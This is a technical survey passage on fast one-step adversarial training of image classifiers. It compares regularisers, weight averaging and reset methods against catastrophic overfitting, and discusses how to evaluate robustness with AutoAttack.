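*SORA* argues that GradAlign needlessly lowers clean accuracy by making the loss linear in random directions, which attackers don't use. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign gave the same clean accuracy as PGD-10 training. Lin and colleagues found that it was 1.6 points more accurate than PGD-10 on clean images at 8/255 but 6.8 points less accurate at 16/255. The objection therefore seems to matter mainly at large budgets, where GradAlign also uses a larger λ.

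### ELLE: testing linearity with loss values

Rocamora and colleagues introduced ELLE, short for efficient local linearity enforcement, in 2024. It tests whether the loss is linear without differentiating through a gradient. *SORA* gives the procedure. ELLE draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the budget and a random number α between 0 and 1, then forms a third point between them, $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$. If the loss were linear, its value at $x_c$ would be the same weighted average of its values at the other two points. The penalty is the squared difference:

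$$\lambda\,\big|L(x_c) - (1-\alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b)\big|^2$$

For the first parabola, the loss is 0 at δ = 0 and δ = 1 and 0.5 at their midpoint, so the squared difference is 0.25. Computing the penalty takes three more forward passes per batch, followed by an ordinary backward pass to update the weights.

The squared difference is usually tiny, so ELLE needs a large λ, and SORA uses the recommended value of 1,000. At that value, a deviation of 0.01 from linearity adds 0.1 to the loss, while the parabola's deviation of 0.5 would add 250, more than 100 times the loss of a network that guesses among ten classes. SORA warns that too large a λ can make the weights overflow, exceeding the largest number the computer can store. A variant called ELLE-A adjusts λ during training.

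You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and kept the best checkpoint. ELLE-A reached 43.52% under AutoAttack in 0.97 hours, which is almost no gain over FGSM-RS with early stopping, at 43.34% in 0.86 hours. GradAlign reached 45.75% but took 3.02 hours. These times are a rough guide, because N-FGSM took 0.58 hours although it makes the same passes as FGSM-RS. ELLE did better on the medical images of PathMNIST, where SORA lists it among the few earlier one-step methods that stayed robust.

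*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* directly penalises the error of the linear approximation, the quantity that γ limits above, and uses a scaled step size.

### Preventing collapse without linearity

A nearly linear loss makes FGSM accurate. However, in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) concluded from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

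*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by simplifying GradAlign in stages. It first made one FGSM example from the clean image and another from a noisy copy, then penalised the difference between the network's outputs on the two instead of comparing gradients. This also prevented the collapse. The next stage dropped the comparison and just trained on noisy images, which also seemed to be enough.

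N-FGSM uses noise in much the same way. In runs by Lin and colleagues at 8/255, it was as robust as GradAlign (47.91% and 47.77% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts) and took less than a third of the time, so there is little reason to use double backpropagation at this budget.

### GAT and NuAT: penalties on the outputs

Guided adversarial training, or GAT, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image:

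$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

The cross-entropy loss uses only the clean image, so the adversarial example affects training only through the penalty. The attack also includes the squared distance in the loss it maximises, which is meant to give it a better gradient direction. At the clean image, both the distance and its gradient are zero, so the attack has to start from noise for this term to have any effect.

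In 2021 the same group replaced the squared distance with a nuclear norm, in a method called NuAT. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches a vector along different perpendicular directions. NuAT puts the output changes of a whole batch into one matrix, with a row for each image and a column for each class. Here are two possible matrices for two images and two classes:

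$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In A, the attack changes a different class's output for each image. The singular values are 3 and 4, so the nuclear norm is 7. In B, the attack changes the same class's output for both images, so the only non-zero singular value is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the nuclear norm is also 5. GAT's penalty is the same in both cases because the squares add up to 25. NuAT penalises attacks like A more because they affect images in different ways.

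GAT and NuAT each need about three passes per batch, one for the attack and one each for the clean and attacked images. In You and Lee's runs, GAT reached 47.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and NuAT reached 47.70%, close to the 48.33% of PGD-10 training. Both took about 60% as long to train as PGD-10.

Neither penalty prevents collapse at larger perturbation budgets. In results from de Jorge and colleagues, reprinted by Lin and colleagues, GAT's accuracy under PGD-50 fell from 50.98% at 8/255 to 14.93% at 12/255 and 1.25% at 16/255. NuAT's accuracy fell from 50.10% to 17.54% and 3.29%. GAT's clean accuracy rose from 76.75% to 82.17% over the same range, although training with a larger budget normally lowers it.

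The parabola shows how this can happen. Its loss is the same at the clean image and after the full FGSM step, so the network's outputs could also be the same at both points. The penalty would then be zero even though the loss still peaked between them. Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure with the penalty from TRADES, a multi-step method that matches the output probabilities on clean and attacked images. When they used it with FGSM-RS at 12/255, the network correctly classified 92.19% of clean images but 0.03% of images attacked with PGD-50.

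### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

You and Lee keep the attack of an existing method but replace the loss on its adversarial examples with an upper bound, which they call QUB. Write Δ = f(x+δ) − f(x) for the change in the logits. As a function of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is convex and its curvature is never more than ½, so

$$L(f(x+\delta)) \;\le\; L(f(x)) + \Delta^\top(p-y) + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

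Here p is the vector of class probabilities on the clean image, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The difference p − y is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so it requires no backward pass. The second term grows when the attack moves the logits in a direction that raises the loss, and the third grows when they move in any direction.

Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 1 and 0 on the clean image, with the first class correct, and the attack changes both to 0.5. The three terms are 0.313, 0.269 and 0.125, so the bound is 0.707, while the true loss is 0.693. The bound is very close for small changes like this. If the attack instead changes logits of 5 and 0 to 0 and 5, the true loss is about 5 and the bound is about 12.6, so QUB penalises large changes much more heavily than cross-entropy does.

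The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so minimising it doesn't limit the worst-case loss.

You and Lee tested QUB with several training methods at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy. In the last column, training starts with QUB and shifts gradually to the ordinary loss.

| Training | Ordinary loss | QUB throughout | QUB with decreasing weight |
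|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% / 43.34% | 71.13% / 38.48% | 72.90% / 39.31% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% / 45.17% | 80.76% / 47.00% | 80.77% / 46.60% |
| GradAlign | 82.93% / 45.75% | 79.75% / 47.33% | 81.83% / 46.74% |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% / 43.52% | 77.60% / 45.51% | 80.96% / 45.55% |
| FGSM-MEP | 81.48% / 48.41% | 80.45% / 48.35% | 81.56% / 48.58% |
| FGSM-UAP | 81.62% / 47.75% | 79.70% / 47.76% | 80.54% / 47.80% |
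| PGD-10 | 81.53% / 48.33% | 80.24% / 49.91% | 82.78% / 49.02% |

QUB adds 1.6 to 2 points to N-FGSM, GradAlign, ELLE-A and PGD training, but almost nothing to FGSM-MEP and FGSM-UAP. Those two already penalise the squared distance between outputs, so QUB is largely redundant there. The extra clean pass adds about 0.3 hours to most one-step runs.

With FGSM-RS, QUB lowers both clean and robust accuracy. You and Lee attribute this to the poor quality of FGSM-RS examples and suggest that QUB smooths the loss in the wrong places. A collapse during training would also explain the result. The low clean accuracy looks like that of a checkpoint saved before the learning rate dropped, as in Jia and colleagues' collapsed FGSM-RS run. If so, QUB did not prevent the collapse and may have made it happen earlier.

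### AAER: examples that lower the loss

An attack step should raise the loss, but in one-step training it sometimes lowers it. Lin and colleagues call an example abnormal if

$$L(\theta,x+\eta,y) > L(\theta,x+\eta+\delta,y)$$

where η is the random start and δ the attack step. On the parabola, a start at δ = 0.25 has a loss of 0.375 and an upward slope. FGSM-RS therefore takes its long step upward, and clipping stops it at δ = 1, where the loss is 0. The example is abnormal even though the gradient at the start was correct.

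When Lin and colleagues trained with FGSM-RS at 16/255, a few abnormal examples appeared before robust accuracy collapsed in epoch 9. Their number rose to 19 times its earlier level at the collapse and to about 66 times that earlier level by epoch 10. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 batches.

They describe a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. To test this, they left the abnormal examples out of training. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so abnormal examples speed up the collapse but are not its only cause. In one FGSM run recorded in SORA, gradient alignment began to fall before the share of abnormal examples changed, which suggests that these examples are also partly a consequence of the collapse.

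Lin and colleagues therefore penalise the abnormal examples instead of removing them. Their method, AAER (abnormal adversarial examples regularization), adds

$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,A + \lambda_3\,\max(D_{abn}-D_{norm},\,0)\Big)$$

for a batch of m images with n abnormal examples. A is the average fall in the loss on the abnormal examples. $D_{abn}$ and $D_{norm}$ are the average squared changes in the logits during the attack step, for abnormal and normal examples. The maximum stops the last term from pushing the abnormal examples' changes below those of normal ones.

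At 16/255, they tried the parts separately. The share n/m alone left robust accuracy at 0.00%, because a count doesn't respond to tiny changes in the weights and so has no useful gradient. It works only as a multiplier for the other parts. The logit term without n/m gave 13.61% clean and 9.77% robust accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. If two images in a batch of 128 are abnormal, removing n/m makes the penalty 64 times stronger, which probably explains the low accuracy. With n/m, the logit term reached 56.65% clean and 23.29% robust accuracy, and adding the loss term A raised these to 64.56% and 23.87%.

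The next table gives accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts on CIFAR-10, from the same experiments.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| FGSM-RS with AAER | 46.14% | 32.17% | 23.87% | 10.62% | 11.2 |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 36.23% | 27.14% | 8.30% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 48.31% | 36.52% | 28.20% | 12.97% | 11.2 |
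| GradAlign | 47.77% | 34.87% | 27.90% | 11.53% | 36.1 |
| PGD-10 (20 steps at 32/255) | 50.67% | 38.60% | 29.34% | 16.10% | 59.1 |

AAER needs no extra pass and adds only 2% to the training time, whereas the FGSM-PGI penalty adds about 40%. The program probably treats the outputs at the random start as fixed numbers, so it needs no weight gradients there.

AAER clearly improves the robustness of FGSM-RS, but N-FGSM without a penalty is more robust than FGSM-RS with AAER at every budget up to 16/255. Adding AAER to N-FGSM gains at most 1.1 points at those budgets. The larger gain at 32/255 has little practical value, since a classifier that always predicts the same class scores 10%.

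AAER also helps on larger networks. With a wide ResNet at 8/255, FGSM-RS collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50, but with AAER it kept 47.58%. On a 200-epoch schedule, AAER prevented the collapse of FGSM-RS but not robust overfitting. N-FGSM with AAER ended at 37.38% on that schedule, compared with 48.31% on the short one.

### Convergence smoothing: a penalty on change between epochs

Zhao and colleagues (2023) propose convergence smoothing, which limits how much the training loss can change from one epoch to the next, because catastrophic overfitting often comes with a sudden change in the loss, as You and Lee explain. FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP with convergence smoothing are called FGSM-RS-CS and FGSM-MEP-CS.

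The approach depends on the training loss changing noticeably during a collapse. If Pan is right that it barely changes, the penalty will have little effect. The loss can also change suddenly for harmless reasons, such as a drop in the learning rate, so the limit must be loose enough to allow normal training.

### When the penalty has the wrong weight

A network can reduce any penalty on changes in the outputs or the loss to zero by giving the same output for every image, but with ten balanced classes it is then right only 10% of the time. A larger weight λ pushes training harder toward this solution. Even a moderate λ can flatten the loss around the training images while leaving adversarial examples within the budget, which is gradient masking. GradAlign is less prone to this because shrinking the gradients doesn't change the cosine between them.

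GAT's results are consistent with mild gradient masking. In You and Lee's tests, GAT had higher accuracy than PGD-10 training against PGD-50 with ten restarts (53.30% to 51.82%) but slightly lower accuracy against AutoAttack (47.96% to 48.33%). Adding QUB to FGSM-MEP and FGSM-UAP showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.7 and 0.9 points against PGD-50 and none against AutoAttack.

You and Lee's remedy for too strong a penalty is to phase it out. In epoch t of T, they train on

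$$\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)L_{QUB} + \frac{t}{T}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

They reason that the bound helps most early in training, while the network is still far from robust, and later lowers clean accuracy. For ELLE-A, the decreasing weight recovered 3.4 points of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. For GradAlign, it recovered 2.1 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points. Lin and colleagues instead raise AAER from zero to full strength over the first 20 epochs of their 200-epoch schedule.

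A weight that suits one dataset can also be wrong for another. GradAlign's λ at 8/255 is 0.2 on CIFAR-10 but 2.5 on SVHN, and doubling the CIFAR-10 budget to 16/255 raises it to 2.0. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose these values on the test sets and interpolated for the budgets in between, which slightly favours their method. For N-FGSM with AAER, λ₂ ranges from 0.25 on Tiny-ImageNet to 8.5 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

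When SORA tested AAER on PathMNIST without this tuning, using its CIFAR-10 weights, AAER reached 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than plain N-FGSM. NuAT's usual weight of 4 made training fail on datasets with many classes, so SORA lowered it to 1. This may be because the nuclear norm can be larger when there are more classes. For the same total squared change, it can be up to √10 (about 3.2) times the Frobenius norm with 10 classes and up to 10 times with 100.

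The range of usable penalty weights can be narrow even on a single dataset. For FGSM-RS with AAER at 16/255, training collapsed with λ₃ = 2.25 and worked with 3.25, and larger values lowered clean accuracy. At the speeds in the table, each 30-epoch run takes under six minutes, so trying five values takes about 28 minutes. That is nearly as long as one PGD-10 run, which takes about 30 minutes and has no penalty weight to choose.

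## Averaging and resetting the model's weights

A network that overfits catastrophically was usually robust a few epochs earlier. Saved weights from that time can serve as a second kind of prior knowledge, alongside stored perturbations. The simplest method returns an old copy of the network instead of the final one. Other methods average the weights over many batches, and one of them resets the network to that average when robustness falls.

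### Early stopping

Early stopping saves the weights after every epoch and returns the copy that was most robust on held-out images. Most experiments still train to the last epoch and choose the copy afterwards. Pan and Yao hold back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and choose the copy with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. In their benchmark, plain FGSM training with early stopping and weight averaging reached 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, although the network from the last epoch of FGSM training normally has no robustness at 8/255.

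Early stopping can only recover a model from before the collapse. In Jia and colleagues' run, FGSM-RS collapsed at epoch 74 of 110, so the last third of training was wasted.

The choice also depends on how reliable the measurement is. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so small differences between epochs mean little. A collapsed network can even have the highest validation accuracy. Pan describes a checkpoint with 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its training-attack direction and a PGD direction was 0.055, compared with about 0.8 for a healthy network. He suggests multiplying the validation score by this cosine, which would have ruled the checkpoint out.

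### How far back an average reaches

An exponential moving average, or EMA, is a second copy of the weights that training updates after every batch:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \kappa\,\bar w + (1-\kappa)\,w$$

Here w stands for the current weights and κ for the decay rate. The weights from k batches ago make up a share $(1-\kappa)\kappa^k$ of the average, so their average age is about 1/(1 − κ) batches. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches, which gives the following figures for the two decay rates in common use:

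| Decay rate | Average age | Share from the latest epoch | Share older than ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 batches (2.6 epochs) | 32% | 2% |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 batches (5.1 epochs) | 18% | 14% |

The average needs no extra pass. For a ResNet-18 it takes about 45 MB of memory and one small calculation per weight and batch.

At a high learning rate, the weights jump around from batch to batch, and averaging cancels out much of this movement. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) cites earlier work in which averaging made networks more robust across many models and datasets, but it also found that averaging doesn't stop robust overfitting. Once the learning rate falls and the network starts to overfit, overfitted weights gradually replace the older ones in the average.

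### Why plain averaging is not enough

The same thing happens after a sudden collapse. Jia and colleagues added two kinds of averaging to FGSM-RS, a plain EMA with κ = 0.999 and their own version, D-EMA. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 73.81% | 37.07% | 83.82% | 0.00% |
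| With plain EMA | 78.75% | 45.15% | 84.90% | 0.00% |
| With D-EMA | 79.44% | 46.63% | 79.50% | 46.57% |

Plain averaging raised the best checkpoint's accuracy by eight points but left the last checkpoint's at zero. If this run also collapsed around epoch 74, it trained for about 14,000 more batches, and the weights from before the collapse made up less than a millionth of the final average.

In most of the collapsed CIFAR-10 runs that Pan examined, the averaged weights stayed robust to the end. Those runs used various methods and the slower decay rate of 0.9995, so they don't show that a slower rate would have kept the average robust in this run.

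### A decay rate that depends on the attack

D-EMA, short for dynamic EMA, tries to keep collapsed weights out of the average. It judges each batch by the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(x+\delta)}{\mathrm{Acc}(x)}$$

This equals 1 − Γ, where Γ is the attack quality that weights the momentum start, and it rises to about 1 after a collapse. The decay rate depends on a threshold ν:

$$\tilde\kappa = \begin{cases}\kappa & \text{if } \Lambda < \nu\\[2pt] \dfrac{\Lambda}{\nu}\,\kappa & \text{if } \Lambda \ge \nu\end{cases}$$

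A higher decay rate gives the current weights a smaller share, which is the intention. As printed, however, the rule goes too far. With κ = 0.999 and a threshold of 0.82, a ratio of 0.95 gives a decay rate of 1.157, and the update becomes

$$\bar w \leftarrow 1.157\,\bar w - 0.157\,w$$

This pushes the average away from the current weights instead of mixing them in. If the current weights stayed fixed, their distance from the average would grow by 15.7% per batch, or by a factor of about two million over 100 batches. That would destroy any network's accuracy, yet the averaged network kept 46.57% accuracy. The code that produced the results must therefore differ from the printed rule, most likely by capping the decay rate at 1.

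With such a cap, D-EMA is almost an on-off switch. The decay rate reaches 1 as soon as Λ is 0.1% above the threshold, and from then on the average doesn't change. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* uses a similar switch, Auto-EMA, which skips the update when the same ratio is too high. The paper's text and formula differ on which side of the threshold to skip, but only skipping high ratios fits the purpose. FGSM-RS with Auto-EMA reached 46.53% under AutoAttack, only 0.04 points from the last D-EMA checkpoint.

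The averaging protects only the averaged copy of the weights from catastrophic overfitting, although both papers say that it prevents the problem. The average never feeds back into training, so the network being trained can still collapse, and any computation after that is wasted. The switch provides automatic early stopping without a validation set. D-EMA's best and last checkpoints are nearly identical, which fits this account, since an average that has stopped changing keeps its accuracy.

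Because the ratio can also rise in a healthy run, a low threshold may freeze the average too early. Still, the exact threshold matters far less than having one. In a test of Auto-EMA with a smoothness penalty, raising the threshold from 0.82 to 0.90 increased clean accuracy from 81.34% to 83.44% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 49.22% to 48.32%.

### FGSM-PGK: start, penalty and average together

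FGSM-PGK combines D-EMA with the weighted momentum start and the penalty that compares the network's outputs before and after the attack step. Jia and colleagues compared it with FGSM-PGI, which has a similar start and penalty but no averaging, and with ten-step PGD training. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset and network | Checkpoint | PGD | FGSM-PGI | FGSM-PGK |
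|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Best | 48.93% | 49.00% | 49.51% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Best | 51.67% | 50.11% | 53.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Best | 25.48% | 25.67% | 26.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Last | 25.58% | 25.42% | 26.35% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | Best | 16.00% | 17.56% | 18.33% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | Last | 12.84% | 15.50% | 17.86% |

FGSM-PGK took 1.2 hours on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the same as FGSM-PGI, while PGD training took 4.4 hours. FGSM-PGK's lead over FGSM-PGI was largest on the wide ResNet, at 3.2 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGK lost 0.5 points of robustness between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 2.1 for FGSM-PGI and 3.2 for PGD training, so D-EMA seems to slow robust overfitting as well. With a 30-epoch cyclic schedule on CIFAR-10, where neither problem has much time to develop, the lead over FGSM-PGI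 was only 0.14 points.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, FGSM-PGK reached 35.70% accuracy under PGD-50 and 66.24% on clean images after 63.7 hours of training. PGD training took 211.2 hours and reached 35.41% and 59.19%, respectively. The comparison doesn't include AutoAttack results for ImageNet.

These results don't establish that one-step training beats multi-step training, because the PGD runs apparently had no averaging, and averaging helps PGD training too.

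The ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the contributions of averaging and the penalty. Every row uses the weighted momentum start:

| Penalty | D-EMA | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 84.92% | 47.50% | 44.92% | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 84.07% | 50.48% | 46.08% | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 81.77% | 54.55% | 49.02% | 1.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 81.58% | 55.31% | 49.51% | 1.2 |

Averaging added 1.2 points without the penalty and 0.5 with it, while the penalty added 3.4 to 4.1. The baseline row in the published table shows 0.00% accuracy, which makes the initialization look far more valuable than it is. That row matches FGSM-RS's last checkpoint, although the table is supposed to show best checkpoints.

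### Resetting the network to its average

Pan feeds the average back into training. If a collapse is a drift of the weights that the training loss barely registers, as he argues, the loss won't pull them back, but the average can. His method trains with an EMA at a decay rate of 0.9995 and adds a check after every epoch:

1. Measure PGD-10 accuracy p of the current weights on the validation images.
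2. Update the best value so far, b = max(b, p).
3. If b − p is more than 8 points, replace the current weights with the average. Skip this if the last reset was less than three epochs ago or if the run has already had five resets.
4. Continue training. At the end, return the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

Suppose the best validation accuracy so far is 50%. A fall to 41% triggers a reset, but a fall to 43% does not, because the gap must exceed 8 points. The restored weights are robust but usually score a little below the earlier peak, so the gap can stay above 8 points for another epoch or two. The three-epoch wait prevents repeated resets during that time. The cap limits the damage when the average is losing robustness.

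The check adds no passes for anyone who already measures validation robustness to choose a checkpoint.

Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in 600 epochs of healthy training, while the first bad epoch of every collapse he observed was at least 9.6 points below. Waiting for a larger drop can ruin the run. When he repeated one run with a threshold of 10, the two runs were identical up to epoch 18. The original then reset at the first bad epoch and finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack, while the repeat reset one epoch later and finished at 7.94%.

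One epoch matters this much because the average keeps incorporating new weights. The latest weights make up about 17% of it after one epoch and about a third after two. Resetting too readily does little harm by comparison. With a threshold of 3 points, three runs each had two to five unnecessary resets and still reached 49.90% to 50.54%.

### The loss underneath the reset

The reset needs a training method whose average stays robust during a collapse. Pan's base method starts each attack by moving every pixel value up or down by ε/2 at random, takes a full FGSM step and clips the result to the budget. It then minimises

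$$L = \mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m(t)\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_a$ are the logits for the clean and the attacked image, $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ are the matrices of these logits for a batch of B images, and CE is the cross-entropy loss with label smoothing. As in GAT, the adversarial example affects training only through the penalties. The first is the nuclear norm from NuAT and the second is the squared distance. Both weights, γ and m, rise linearly during training. (On CIFAR-10, the loss also includes a small term on the logits of the wrong classes, left over from the method's development.)

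A run takes 1.05 hours with the extra forward computation on clean images, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD training.

The right penalty weights vary greatly between datasets. Pan uses a maximum γ of 4.0 on CIFAR-10, 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. A maximum of 4.0 gave only 11.20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet.

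### Results, and how often the reset acted

Pan compares his method with the published benchmark results. All figures are AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's base method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

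These are the best results for a fast method on all three datasets, but the reset never acted in the reported runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so those results come from the base method alone. On CIFAR-100, the lead over LIET also depends on tuning. With γ at 1.0 and m at 2.5, the base method averaged 26.10%, half a point below LIET. Pan reports the AutoAttack accuracy of each setting he tried, and if he also used it to choose the settings, the comparison slightly favours his method.

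On CIFAR-10, two of the four runs without the reset collapsed, ending at 7.57% and 7.48%, and the other two averaged 50.67%. With the reset, all four finished between 50.19% and 50.61%. Pan concludes that the reset removed the collapses, but it acted in only one of the four runs. (He reports three resets in that run in his text and four in his table.) The other run that had collapsed without the reset rule reached 50.40% with it but never triggered a reset, so the difference must come from chance. Pan notes that adding measurements to the program changes the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse.

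### What the controls show

The evidence that resetting works comes mainly from repeated tests on the run that needed it. When Pan reset this run at epoch 18 without checking any measurement, it reached 49.99%. The averaged weights therefore repair the run, and the validation check only determines when to reset. Resetting at a fixed epoch isn't a usable method, because nobody would know the right epoch in advance. When he responded to the drop by changing the training loss instead of the weights, the run ended at 7.05%.

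He also tried pulling the weights gently towards the average throughout training. Every eight batches, this version compares the averaged network's predictions with the current network's on adversarial examples, and moves the weights in proportion to any disagreement above a set level. Four of five runs finished above 50%, but the fifth lost robustness so slowly that the disagreement never reached that level, and it ended at 7.14%. A pull 2.5 times as strong ruined training, which ended at 8.15%, presumably because it also undid useful learning.

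Plain FGSM training doesn't benefit from either version. The continuous pull left it at 0.00%. The reset gave 38.34%, about one point above what early stopping and averaging had achieved in the benchmark. Without the wait and the cap, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs and did slightly worse. In plain FGSM training, the average drifts along with the weights and soon stops being robust, so resetting to it doesn't restore robustness. Resets can therefore supplement methods that collapse occasionally, but they don't fix methods that collapse every time.

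### How much four runs can establish

Pan trained four networks each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and three on Tiny-ImageNet. If a method collapses with probability $q$, the chance of no collapse in four runs is $(1-q)^4$, which is 5% when $q$ is 0.53. Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are therefore still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. This limit is no lower than the base method's observed rate of one in two. Lowering it to 10% would take 29 runs without a collapse, or about 30 hours of training on CIFAR-10.

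The rule also responds only to validation accuracy, a weakness that more runs wouldn't fix. One of the two runs that collapsed without resets still looked robust on validation images at the end, so no threshold would have triggered a reset. Its clean test accuracy had jumped, and a similar jump on validation images might serve as a second trigger, but Pan did not test this.

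## Choosing a method and checking the trained model

Published scores for fast adversarial training are hard to compare because experiments differ in schedule, network, labels and weight averaging. Each of these can change robust accuracy by more than the gap between the better methods. Choosing a method therefore requires a reliable way to check a trained model and a comparison that keeps the rest of the training fixed.

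### A checking procedure

The following steps are in the order in which they come up during a project. Each one catches a particular mistake.

1. Before training, set aside 1,000 or 2,000 training images, and use only these to choose checkpoints and settings. If the test images make that choice, the winner is partly the checkpoint that happened to do well on them, and its test score comes out too high.
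2. After every epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images, and log clean and FGSM accuracy beside it. This catches catastrophic overfitting, during which clean and FGSM accuracy often rise. An attack with only three steps can miss it, as happened in Pan's runs.
3. Save the best checkpoint and the last one. A large gap between them reveals a collapse or robust overfitting, which the best checkpoint alone would hide.
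4. Run AutoAttack on both checkpoints with the full test set. This catches gradient masking, which PGD can miss.
5. Repeat the training with at least two more random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. This catches methods that work only some of the time.
6. Record the total training time and peak GPU memory, and count the runs spent on tuning. This catches methods whose single runs are fast but whose settings take many runs to find.

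Using the full test set matters because the accuracies of good methods often differ by less than one percentage point. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 images and about 1.6 points with 1,000.

AutoAttack takes much longer than PGD-10, so it makes sense to run it on saved checkpoints rather than after every epoch. Pan used only AutoAttack's two PGD-like attacks while trying out settings. On his models, adding the other two changed the result by at most 0.02 points. The final check should still use all four, because one of them, Square Attack, works without gradients.

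### Why more PGD steps cannot replace AutoAttack

The FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao's comparison of over twenty methods, shows that testing with PGD can be badly misleading. FGSM-CKPT, which the benchmark calls SSAT, tests several points along the attack step. On CIFAR-10 it kept 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50 but 38.33% under AutoAttack. PGD training without weight averaging kept 46.31% under PGD-50, five points less than SSAT, and 44.33% under AutoAttack, six points more.

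Exposing this would have taken a different kind of attack, such as one that maximises a different loss. A longer PGD attack would probably not have been enough, since going from 10 steps to 50 lowered SSAT's accuracy only from 52.40% to 51.46%.

DDG, a newer one-step method proposed by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, shows the effect of the loss more directly. In each batch of 128, it gives a smaller perturbation budget to the eight or so images the network classifies least confidently and a larger budget to a similar number it classifies most confidently. When the network misclassifies an attacked image, DDG also changes its training label, raising the target for the correct class and lowering it for the most probable wrong one.

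On CIFAR-10, DDG reached 59.33% accuracy under PGD-50, about four points more than any other method in the comparison. Under AutoAttack it reached 48.08%, slightly less than FGSM-PGI (48.60%) and FGSM-PGK (48.94%). Most of DDG's drop comes from changing the attack's loss. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which tries to raise the highest wrong logit above the correct one, reduced DDG's accuracy to 49.86% on its own.

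Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks' aims. They say that PGD pushes an image towards any wrong class, while C&W looks for the easiest one, and that DDG's sharper class boundaries help against PGD but not C&W. Their ablation suggests that part of the PGD result is not real robustness. Removing the label change lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 60.44% to 58.21% but raised it under C&W from 49.86% to 50.87%. An attacker can choose either loss, so robustness should be judged by the lower accuracy.

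AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. Pan and Yao ran a second strong attack, the constraint-relaxation (CR) attack, on every model. Accuracy under the two attacks usually differed by at most 0.2 points, but on CIFAR-100, PGD training without averaging had 21.44% accuracy under AutoAttack and 20.81% under CR.

Another check is to compare which images are hard for different models under attack. Pan ranked 500 validation images by difficulty under AutoAttack for 16 healthy models and found that the rankings were similar, with an average Kendall rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). A collapsed model's correlation with the others was only 0.386. Low agreement is a reason to examine a model more closely, but high agreement proves little because ranking the images by their difficulty without an attack already gives a correlation of 0.79.

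### The FastAT Benchmark

Hein and his co-authors created RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard of robust models, to standardise robustness measurements with AutoAttack. Pan and Yao object that its entries use different networks, training lengths and data. Some leading models were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. A model's rank is therefore weak evidence that its training algorithm is better.

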